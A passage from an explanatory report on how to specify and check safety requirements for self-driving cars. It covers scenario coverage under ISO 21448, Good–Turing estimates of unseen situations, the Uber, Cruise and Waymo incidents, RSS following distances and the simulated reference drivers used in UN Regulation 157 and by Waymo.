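Developers are supposed to catch such problems by repeating the validation at every level of the design, checking that the whole would meet its requirements if the parts met theirs. This is the same implication as in Jackson and Zave's turnstile example, with the parts' requirements as the specification and the machine's requirement as the goal. Hawkins and colleagues add that somebody has to explain why the lower-level requirement is sufficient for the higher-level one, and that a database link between the two is not enough. For the excavator, that explanation would have to include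 how long the arm takes to stop, so the mistake would be hard to miss.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

All of this checks the requirements against a list, and the list will be incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an environment as open as a city street. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, deals with this by dividing scenarios into four areas:

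| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers should make known hazardous scenarios (area 2) less likely to cause dangerous behaviour, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), which move to area 2 once found. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating such scenarios, the standard (ISO 21448) suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

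Diagrams of the four areas can mislead, because a small area 3 looks reassuring. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) highlights the standard's warning that an area's size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A developer might find 900 of 1,000 hazardous scenarios and still miss the one that would kill the most people.

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish between not knowing a quantity and not knowing that something exists. They give the example of an imaginary universe of two planets. Astronomers can improve their estimates of the planets' positions by observing them for longer. But if there is a third planet that nobody knows about, the predictions will be wrong in a way that better measurements of the first two won't fix. They think developers of cars that drive in an open environment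 can never completely rule out this second kind of unknown.

### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians can nevertheless estimate how often a system will meet something new. The method comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 encounters and sorts them into types, and 40 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

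$$\hat{P}(\text{new type}) = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of encounters.

This works because any of the 10,000 encounters can be treated as if it hadn't happened yet. Its type would then be new only if none of the other 9,999 encounters belonged to it, which is true of 40 of the 10,000. If the next encounter comes from the same mix, its chance of being a new type should also be about 0.4%. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a day should therefore expect about four a day of types missing from its records, at least at first.

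A related formula estimates how many new types a longer test would find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives it as

$$\hat{U} = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

where $t$ is the length of the extra test as a multiple of the first one, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the numbers of types seen twice and three times. If the fleet saw 16 types twice and 8 types three times, another 5,000 encounters ($t = 0.5$) should reveal about 20 − 4 + 1 = 17 new types, ignoring the small later terms. The formula works well only up to about double the original data. For another 100,000 encounters the first terms are 400, −1,600 and 8,000, which is no use to anyone. Developers therefore can't use a short pilot to predict what a large fleet will meet over several years.

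The 0.4% figure depends on the encounters being independent and on future encounters coming from the same mix as past ones. If ten cars pass the same burst water main, those encounters aren't independent, and counting them separately makes a burst main look like a familiar type. Ten thousand encounters in a Phoenix summer can't be used to estimate what the car would meet in a Boston winter.

The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the types. "Pedestrian crosses the road" might occur thousands of times, but "pedestrian pushing a bicycle crosses four lanes at night" only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) tested this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from motion sensors worn during 14 everyday activities. Dividing the activities by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of activity in poorly covered types rose each time,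 although the data were the same. A company could therefore get a low figure by using broad types. The figure is meaningful only if encounters of the same type need the same response.

Seeing a type once also isn't much of a test, so Pal and colleagues measure the share of future cases that belong to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of five and fine categories, that share was about 95% for both the motion data and a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. These are small datasets, and a large fleet would do better on common types. But the results show that coverage falls quickly when a type must be seen more than once to count as covered.

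*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) also describes earlier proofs that, for some patterns of rare types, the ratio between the Good–Turing estimate and the true value does not converge to one, however much data people collect. The ratio does converge to one for certain patterns with a long tail of rare types, but a developer would need some reason to think that events on the road follow such a pattern.

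For safety, the estimate's worst flaw is that it counts encounters regardless of how much harm they cause. If one type occurs once in 10 million encounters and always kills someone, a test of 10,000 encounters has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. The type changes the true chance of meeting something new by only 0.00001 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.4% would look the same with or without it. But if the car has one encounter per mile, this type alone would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the total American road death rate in 2013.

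Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by how much harm it could cause. This helps with unseen combinations of known features, such as a wheelchair user on a flooded crossing, because people can imagine them and judge how dangerous they are. It doesn't help with features nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore most useful when it is high, as a warning that the list is far from complete. A low estimate doesn't show that the system is safe.

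### Uber in Tempe

For each accident and near miss of the past decade, we can ask whether a requirement was missing, wrong or not met. The answers give some idea of whether this kind of checking would have helped.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the summary that accompanies NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the official accident report. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and had ample distance to stop.

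The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and could not predict her path correctly.

Uber presumably wanted its cars not to hit pedestrians anywhere, so the car as a whole failed to meet its requirement, but the software that recognises people had no requirement covering pedestrians away from crossings. "Pedestrians" had become "pedestrians at crossings" between the car's requirements and the software's, much as the excavator's limit was passed to the controller without its purpose. People cross roads away from crossings every day, so this scenario belonged in area 2, and if a table had included a row for it, the second column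 of that row would have been empty.

Another requirement was wrong. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software held back emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. This design relied on the person in the driver's seat to pay attention and take over. But the driver was watching a video, and Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported. That cut made it less likely that the driver would be paying attention.

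Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The fix was feasible once someone asked for it, but at the time of the crash Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, so it is unclear who would have been responsible for requesting it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

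On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise's cars were meant to stay put after some kinds of collision. But in this case the software mistook the collision for a side impact, according to Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers. It then applied the rule for pulling over. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

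The fallback was wrong here because it was safe only if the car correctly identified what had just happened. The third check in Activity 11 is supposed to find such faults. A reviewer following the SACE method would ask what happens if the car fails to detect a person underneath it and pulls over, and would see that it could drag the person. A better requirement would be for the car to stay still after any collision unless it can establish that nobody is underneath or close beside it.

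It would have been enough for Cruise to list the scenario "a person is under the car after a collision". A person can end up under a car in many ways, and the car should stay still in all of them. Cruise could have argued that nobody would have listed a scenario in which another driver throws a pedestrian in front of the car. Perhaps nobody would have, but the list didn't need that much detail. This is a reason to write scenarios around the decision the machine has to take, as Hawkins and colleagues do, rather than around the chain of events that led up to it.

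### Waymo's school buses and construction zones

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, and wait until the signals end. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove round it while the stop sign was still out. Federal regulators opened an investigation. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. Some happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

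The law is clear and Waymo knew about it, so it is hard to believe that a requirement was missing. The simplest explanation is that the cars didn't meet it. But in the Atlanta case, the requirement may also have described an event instead of a state. If it told the car to stop *when* it meets a bus with its signals on, rather than to stay stopped *while* the signals are on, a car could stop, then treat the bus as an ordinary obstacle, and still meet the requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo made this mistake, because the company doesn't publish its detailed requirements.

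The requirement "stop when the signals are on" may also have rested on a false premise, since it protects children only if the car can always see the signals. Waymo said that its car in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which it could not see the lights or the stop sign. A safer requirement is to treat a stopped school bus as loading or unloading until the car can see that the signals are off. As with the repair for Cruise, the car then has to rule out the danger before it moves. It will also wait needlessly more often, which annoys people and occasionally causes rear-end collisions, so developers can't use the same wording for every hazard.

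Waymo suspended its motorway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, which raises a question about the operating context. Roadworks are a known scenario. Hawkins and colleagues use emergency roadworks on a motorway as an example, and suggest that the car could slow down, hand most of the driving to a person, or both. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it can only slow down or stay out altogether.

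If Waymo required its cars to stay out of closed lanes, they didn't meet that requirement, probably because they failed to recognise the closures. If the cars were allowed to drive through roadworks but had no suitable speed limit for them, a requirement was missing. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these happened. Either way, suspending the motorway service was a sound response, because it removed the scenario while engineers worked on the cause. Gansch and Adee recommend restricting operation in this way as the first choice where it is practical, since a car doesn't need a requirement for a situation it never enters.

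All three companies ran into trouble with scenarios that a competent reviewer could have listed in advance. This suggests that a developer with limited time should first check the obvious scenarios carefully, including what happens when the machine gets them wrong. Unknown scenarios may still be important, because regulators and journalists may pay more attention to failures that look avoidable, and people could blame a strange crash on bad luck.

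### Reopening the requirements

The SACE guidance covers only the work before a system enters service, so developers need another way to update the requirements with what they learn on the road. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to track safety performance indicators and use field reports to find new risks, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. A useful indicator tests a particular assumption. For the school bus requirement, developers could track how often the car passes a stopped bus whose signals it could not see, which can alert them to a problem long before a child gets hurt.

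When something goes wrong, the response should depend on what failed:

- If no row in the table describes what happened, the developers should add one, and look for similar scenarios that are also missing.
- If the system met all its requirements and still caused danger, a requirement or a premise is wrong. The claim for that scenario no longer holds, even if the fleet's overall record is good.
- If the system broke a requirement, the engineers should fix the system. They should also check whether the requirements for its parts still carry the original intent, because otherwise the fault may come back in another form, as it may have done in Austin.

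Developers don't have to stop the fleet each time something odd happens on the road. They might object that they would never finish, since this happens almost every week, but a new type of encounter that the car handled safely needs only a new row and a short justification. Even a single severe near miss, however, should suspend the affected part of the service until somebody has checked the claim again.

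A harder objection is that this approach uses the public to find the gaps. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if dangerous surprises come from very many rare events, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any company could afford. In that case, developers will discover some of them in traffic, among people who never agreed to take part. Developers can reduce the danger by starting with few vehicles and low speeds, so that the first encounter with a new scenario is less likely to be fatal. They should also restart the Good–Turing count whenever the service moves to a new city or season, because the old figure was based on a different mix of encounters.

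## Turning "careful and competent" into numbers

A list of requirements can cover every known hazardous scenario and still contain phrases such as "a safe distance" or "as a careful and competent driver would". Nobody can fail a car on these requirements until someone decides how many metres are safe and how quickly that driver brakes. Companies and regulators have used formulas, simulated drivers and human examiners to make these decisions. The results can differ by a factor of two or more, often because of a few assumed values.

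### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye tried to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), begins with five common-sense rules. The first, not to hit anyone from behind, is the rule that Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined for the effects of ice and tyres.

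To find the safe distance, RSS supposes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as anyone should expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up. It then brakes, but only as hard as it can be sure of managing. The formula uses six quantities:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear car and the front vehicle
- $\rho$, the rear car's response time
- $a$, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
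- $b_{\min}$, the least it will brake afterwards
- $b_{\max}$, the hardest the front vehicle will brake

A vehicle that brakes steadily at $b$ from speed $v$ stops after $v^2/2b$. The rest follows in three steps:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
2. It then needs another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$ to stop.
3. The front vehicle stops after travelling $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$.

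The gap has to make up the difference:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

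Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $a = 2$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 | 1,280 |
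| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 | 1,660 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 | 2,450 |

Drivers often learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at 30 metres per second. Depending on the values used to define "careful and competent", that gap is either far too short or longer than it needs to be.

Other vehicles keep changing speed, so RSS also specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes shorter than $d$. The car must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car stops. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and at that instant the gap is still just long enough for this braking to prevent one. A car that always responds this way will therefore never hit a vehicle in front that behaves as RSS assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of this kind for cars driving in the same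 direction and for cars driving towards each other.

The proof fails if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 11 fewer metres. In the worst case that the formula allows for, a following car that had kept the 39-metre gap and broken no rule would hit it at about 42 km/h.

### Who should choose the values

Three of the values, the response time, the acceleration and the least braking, describe the car itself. In Jackson and Zave's formula they belong to the specification, and testers can check on a track whether the car meets them. The manufacturer is the natural party to propose them because it knows its own brakes. The front vehicle's hardest braking is a premise about other people's vehicles. The manufacturer has a reason to assume a low figure for it, because customers may dislike a car that leaves long gaps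 for others to pull into.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the values. They accept that the values could differ between dry and icy roads, and between robots and human drivers, because a robot usually responds faster. They also explain that regulators can't simply choose the safest figure, because if $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The gaps of 39 and 103 metres would then grow to 95 and 159.

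A survey of vehicles could establish how many can brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. Ignoring those vehicles means accepting some crashes, so deciding whether to ignore them is part of defining "sufficiently safe". A regulator that sets the figure should therefore publish its estimate of how many vehicles exceed it.

Some of the values also reflect a judgment about blame. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, RSS requires both to brake, but the one going the wrong way must brake harder. That seems fair, but engineers could easily assume the values differ because of what the cars' brakes can do.

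### The simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h and leaves the distance at higher speeds to each country's rules. At 60 km/h, the gap must be at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. RSS would require 17 metres with the most favourable values in the earlier table and 44 metres with the least favourable.

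The regulation also forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, officials can simulate a careful and competent driver in the same situation. The system must avoid any collision that the simulated driver avoids. If the simulated driver crashes, the collision may count as unpreventable, so a poor simulated driver makes the test easier to pass. The regulation separately requires the system to avoid any collision that it safely can, but this is hard to enforce without a reference driver.

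The most dangerous common case is a cut-in, where a slower vehicle moves over from the next lane. The regulation has a simple formula for it. The system must avoid a collision if

$$\text{time to collision} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is a delay in seconds before the brakes take full effect. The system must cope with any gap longer than 12 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and any gap longer than 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The time to collision is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the rule applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

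The regulation also offers two simulated drivers. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, refers to one of them as the Japanese driver model. It reacts to a cut-in as follows:

1. The driver notices when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
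3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision, measured from the moment of noticing the danger. The car uses up more than half of that distance before the brakes come on.

The other simulated driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed. "Fuzzy" means that it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of choosing between safe and unsafe. It first checks whether the other vehicle, at its current sideways speed, would reach the car's path before the car had passed. If so, it calculates two scores:

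- The proactive score allows for the other vehicle braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared. It is 0 if the car could stop behind it with comfortable braking of 4, and 1 if even braking at 6 would not be enough.
- The critical score assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, so it rises above 0 only when a collision is close.

While the critical score is 0, the driver brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared, in proportion to the proactive score. As the critical score rises above 0, the braking increases from 4 to as much as 6. In both cases, the driver brakes after a delay of 0.75 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other vehicle at 20. The driver brakes gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, if the gap is 90 metres, and at about 5 if it is 18 metres.

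This driver model can anticipate a cut-in, which the Japanese one can't, but it reacts too easily. At 90 metres, the car would need ten seconds to pass the other vehicle. If the sideways gap is 1.6 metres, a drift of 16 centimetres per second would bring the other vehicle into the car's path in that time. Many drivers drift that fast within their lane.

### Four models on the same motorway traffic

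In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared RSS, the regulation's formula and the two simulated drivers, using drone recordings of traffic on German motorways near Cologne. They selected 99 severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less, and put each model in the place of the driver behind. Nobody crashed in the recordings, so any model that crashed had wrongly classed a preventable situation as unpreventable.

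They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes, so there was no cut-in to brake for.

| Model | Crashes in 99 real cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |
| Japanese driver model | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cases where the formula or the Japanese model crashed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 metres per second squared, because they had seen the cut-in coming and eased off early. A regulator using either model would have excused a system for crashing in situations that ordinary drivers handled calmly.

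The Fuzzy Safety Model braked needlessly in about 6% of the pairs, but mostly gently. RSS braked needlessly much less often, but it braked hard each time, which could surprise the driver behind. In some simulated cut-ins, RSS caused the crash by braking. The car would have passed safely ahead of the other vehicle if it had kept its speed, but braking left it alongside as the other vehicle moved over.

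The models differ less when there is nothing to anticipate. Mattas and colleagues tried three models in a situation where the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. All three could stop in time at 60 km/h but had a few unavoidable crashes at motorway speeds. In such cases, the result depends mainly on the assumed response time and braking.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Mattas and colleagues developed the Fuzzy Safety Model themselves and successfully proposed it for the regulation. Mobileye designed RSS as rules for a car to follow, rather than as a way to classify crashes. A clean record in 99 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, by the 3/*n* rule. The recordings contain no crashes, so they can't show whether a model avoids crashes that no human could.

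The Japanese model may also have done worse than the current regulation implies. Mattas and colleagues describe a driver who recognises a cut-in after the other vehicle has moved a further 0.72 metres sideways, whereas the 2023 text gives the driver 0.4 seconds. The two agree only if the vehicle is moving sideways at 1.8 metres per second. At 0.6 metres per second, 0.72 metres takes 1.2 seconds, so the driver they tested would have reacted much later than the one in the regulation. Small differences in how programmers read a regulation can evidently change which systems pass.

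A related problem is how to describe the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the regulation reduces each type of scenario to a few parameters without further consideration. It compares how the driver models perform in recorded scenarios and in simplified versions of them. A real driver may drift towards the lane marking, hesitate and then move over quickly. A simplified version with a steady sideways speed gives the simulated driver a different amount of warning.

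Mattas and colleagues raise a broader limitation of any such pass mark. Defining the situations a system must handle makes testing straightforward, but it isn't enough to estimate how many crashes the system will prevent overall. That also requires knowing how often each situation occurs.

### The same drivers in near-crashes

Most of the motorway cut-ins were fairly mild. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two simulated drivers on emergencies. Their data came from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which a slower vehicle cut in and the driver braked hard to avoid it. They then replaced the driver's braking with a constant speed and let a simulated driver take over. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 would have ended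 in a crash.

The Japanese model usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed three times. In all three crashes the other vehicle moved over quickly. The model uses only the other vehicle's position, not its sideways speed, and its delay is always the same, whereas a person who sees a car swerving towards them reacts more urgently.

The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds overall and by more than 2 seconds in five events. It once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

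The sample includes only events in which a human driver avoided a crash, so the humans' perfect record is partly a result of the selection. This probably matters little, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. Other features of the sample suggest that it underrepresents good drivers. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and most drivers who slowed down early would never have triggered the recording system. Olleja and colleagues think that their drivers were average or worse. If so, a careful and competent driver should have reacted sooner than these drivers did, but the Japanese model reacted later.

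Three crashes in 24 are too few to give a reliable rate, which could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. But the explanation for the crashes is convincing without a precise rate, because readers can check in the regulation that the driver's delay doesn't depend on urgency.

The Fuzzy Safety Model may have the opposite fault. If it starts braking at a harmless wobble, it may avoid a crash when the other vehicle later swerves, even where an excellent driver would have crashed. A car could then fail the test for not doing something that no human could do. That is a different standard from the one in the regulation, though some people would welcome it because they want machines to do better than people. Manufacturers might meet it with cars that slow down at every wobble and annoy or endanger the drivers behind. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other vehicle's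 sideways speed, and checking the timing of the braking as well as the number of crashes.

Both simulated drivers may become less important. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new UN regulation on automated driving. The guidance proposed for that regulation leaves manufacturers to define a good driver, so more companies might design their own reference driver, as Waymo has done.

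### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo simulates situations in which another road user creates a danger, and compares how often its software and NIEON crash and how often they have a crash that causes injury.

NIEON takes longer to respond when the signs of danger build up slowly, as when a car ahead gradually slows down, than when they appear at once. Varying the response time in this way avoids the fault that Olleja and colleagues found in the Japanese model. Waymo modeled the response time by fitting a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began.

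Waymo's earlier simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler didn't show whether a good human driver could have avoided the same crashes, so in 2022 Waymo compared its software with NIEON in reconstructed fatal crashes, with each in the role of the driver who has to respond. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for NIEON.

These figures are four years old, and the software has changed a great deal since, but they still show how demanding the benchmark is. The real drivers avoided none of these crashes, so a driver who simply pays attention would be far safer than they were. Meeting that standard is more impressive than beating the average driver.

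Waymo also controls how strict the test is, because it chooses NIEON's response time. If it made NIEON respond 0.2 seconds later, NIEON would travel 4 metres further before braking at 20 metres per second. NIEON would then crash more often, so Waymo's software could pass with a worse record. Waymo says it bases the choice on the minimum level of risk it considers acceptable. That is a reasonable basis, but it means the company decides what is safe enough, designs the test and applies it to its own software. An outside body could set the response time without redesigning the model.

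The comparison covers only dangerous situations that someone else starts. A car could respond very well to other people's mistakes and still keep getting into trouble through its own odd manoeuvres, so Waymo combines this test with others.

### Learning the benchmark from human driving

According to *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), formulas with a few parameters, such as RSS and the Japanese driver model, can handle interactions among only one to three road users, and they ignore the quality of the ride. The paper proposes training a large model on human driving from the area where the automated car will operate. This model would then show what a capable human would do at, for example, a junction full of cyclists.

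But people also have bad habits. If most drivers on a motorway leave a one-second gap, the model will learn that a 30-metre gap is normal at 30 metres per second, which is shorter than any of the RSS distances above. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore treats human data as evidence about driving, not as the truth about how a car should behave. It also warns that learned models may be unreliable in rare situations, where a benchmark matters most.

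It proposes comparing a car's movements with what a pedestrian, a cyclist or another driver would expect. Developers would have to state which data they used, which observer they had in mind, how far ahead they predicted (typically 3 to 5 seconds in a city) and how they checked the prediction's accuracy. Without these details, no one could verify a claim of "normal driving".

Developers could train the model only on good drivers, in line with the British draft principles, but somebody would then have to decide which recordings qualify. A driver looking at a phone is fairly easy to exclude, but it is much harder to decide whether an attentive driver who pulls out into a tight gap was competent or careless.

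### Asking examiners

Driving examiners make that kind of judgement every day. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests in Britain, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, based on the framework that examiners use for human drivers. According to the *Automated vehicles* consultation, officials will first use these competencies to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes, and expect them to help with full authorisation later.

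The Dutch authority, RDW, is considering the trainee-examiner standard for lane-keeping systems, which Regulation 157 also covers. Assessors would compare the car's driving with that standard in several categories. The same system could therefore be judged against a simulated driver with a fixed delay in one assessment and against a trainee examiner's standard in another.

Examiners can notice things that none of the models measure, such as hesitation at a junction or a car creeping towards a pedestrian crossing. They can also take account of circumstances that nobody wrote into a formula. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a thorough way to judge good driving.

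An examiner sees very few emergencies, however. The search behind Olleja and colleagues' study found 685 severe cut-ins among more than 3,000 drivers, so it found none for most of them. An examiner is unlikely to see one during an hour's drive. Even 100 drives of 20 miles each without a dangerous mistake would show only that such mistakes happen less often than about once every 670 miles.

A human candidate who gives way properly to one cyclist on a driving test will probably do so for the next, even if the next has a trailer or an unusual coat. A machine that passes the same test may have learned something narrower, as Uber's software did with pedestrians at crossings. The driving test works partly because examiners know how people learn, and they have much less experience of how software fails.

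Two examiners may also disagree about the same manoeuvre, which gives a manufacturer grounds to appeal. One remedy is to turn their judgements into numbers. Reddy and colleagues propose a framework that attaches measurable criteria to each competency, so officials could use the same criteria in simulation and after release. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to find suitable values for such criteria. Expert assessors watch people drive and record their opinions as they watch. A driver counts as competent while quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead stay within the range the assessors accept.

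If assessors on a Dutch motorway consistently accepted gaps of 1.5 seconds and criticised gaps of 1 second, the minimum acceptable gap would lie between the two and would have a clearer basis than an assumed figure. Italian assessors might accept a shorter gap, and covering Europe's countries and driving cultures would take a much larger study. The assessors would also see hardly any sudden cut-ins, so the pass mark for emergencies would still have to come from a formula or a simulated driver.

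## Using simulation to show people the specified behaviour

Most people can't tell from reading "the car shall begin braking within 0.5 seconds" whether they would want that car on their street. They may find it much easier to judge if they can watch the car drive. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy suggests using simulation to show them, and Hawkins and colleagues add that simulation lets developers validate earlier and explore more situations than they could with the real machine.

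Before anyone has written the real software, developers can simulate the specification by running a simple program that does exactly what the requirements demand. Once the software is finished, they can run it in the simulator to check whether it meets the requirements, which is verification. In Jackson and Zave's terms, simulating the specification makes S true by construction, so people can concentrate on whether the goal follows.

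The requirements have to change if the simple program obeys all of them and still hits a pedestrian. If the simple program stops in time but the finished software doesn't, engineers have to fix the software, but simulating the specification can't reveal that fault. If Uber had simulated "do not hit pedestrians" before the Tempe crash, viewers would have seen the car stop for a woman walking a bicycle across the road and been falsely reassured about the real software.

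Hawkins and colleagues also suggest feeding recorded sensor data to the real hardware, since simulating a whole system can cost too much. This helps check how the hardware responds to real camera images, but a recording doesn't change when the simulated car brakes, so it can't show people what would have happened next.

### Building the simulation

The simulator gives the simple program the position and speed of everything in its line of sight, and the program applies the written rules. So it doesn't need cameras or machine learning.

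The simulated car should drive only as safely as the requirements demand. If they permit any speed up to 30 mph, it should drive at 30, and if they allow half a second before braking, it should wait the full half second. A considerate programmer might make the car slow down near a school, but viewers would then approve the requirements because of something the real car need not do. For the same reason, when no requirement covers a situation, the program should stop and report the gap instead of choosing a sensible action.

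The simulations should use the list of hazardous scenarios, with ordinary drives mixed in. Viewers should be able to change quantities such as how wet the road is or how far ahead a child appears. Each run needs at least three views. The passenger's view shows how sudden the braking is, the pedestrian's shows how close the car comes, and the view from above shows who could see whom.

For other machines, the simulation may need hardly any graphics. The rule suggested earlier for an insulin pump would require an audible alarm within 30 seconds whenever blood sugar is below 4 millimoles per litre. Developers could run this rule on readings from past patients and play the alarms to nurses at the times they would have sounded. If a patient's readings hover between 3.9 and 4.1 all night, the alarm will keep starting and stopping. The nurses would notice this within minutes, and clinicians could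 then decide how far the reading must rise before the alarm resets.

### A session about parked vans

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on a street with a 30 mph limit and delivery vans parked along one side. Its draft requirements are that the car shall obey the speed limit and that, when a pedestrian enters its path, it shall brake at 7 metres per second squared after no more than 0.5 seconds. The organisers invite residents, likely passengers and the company.

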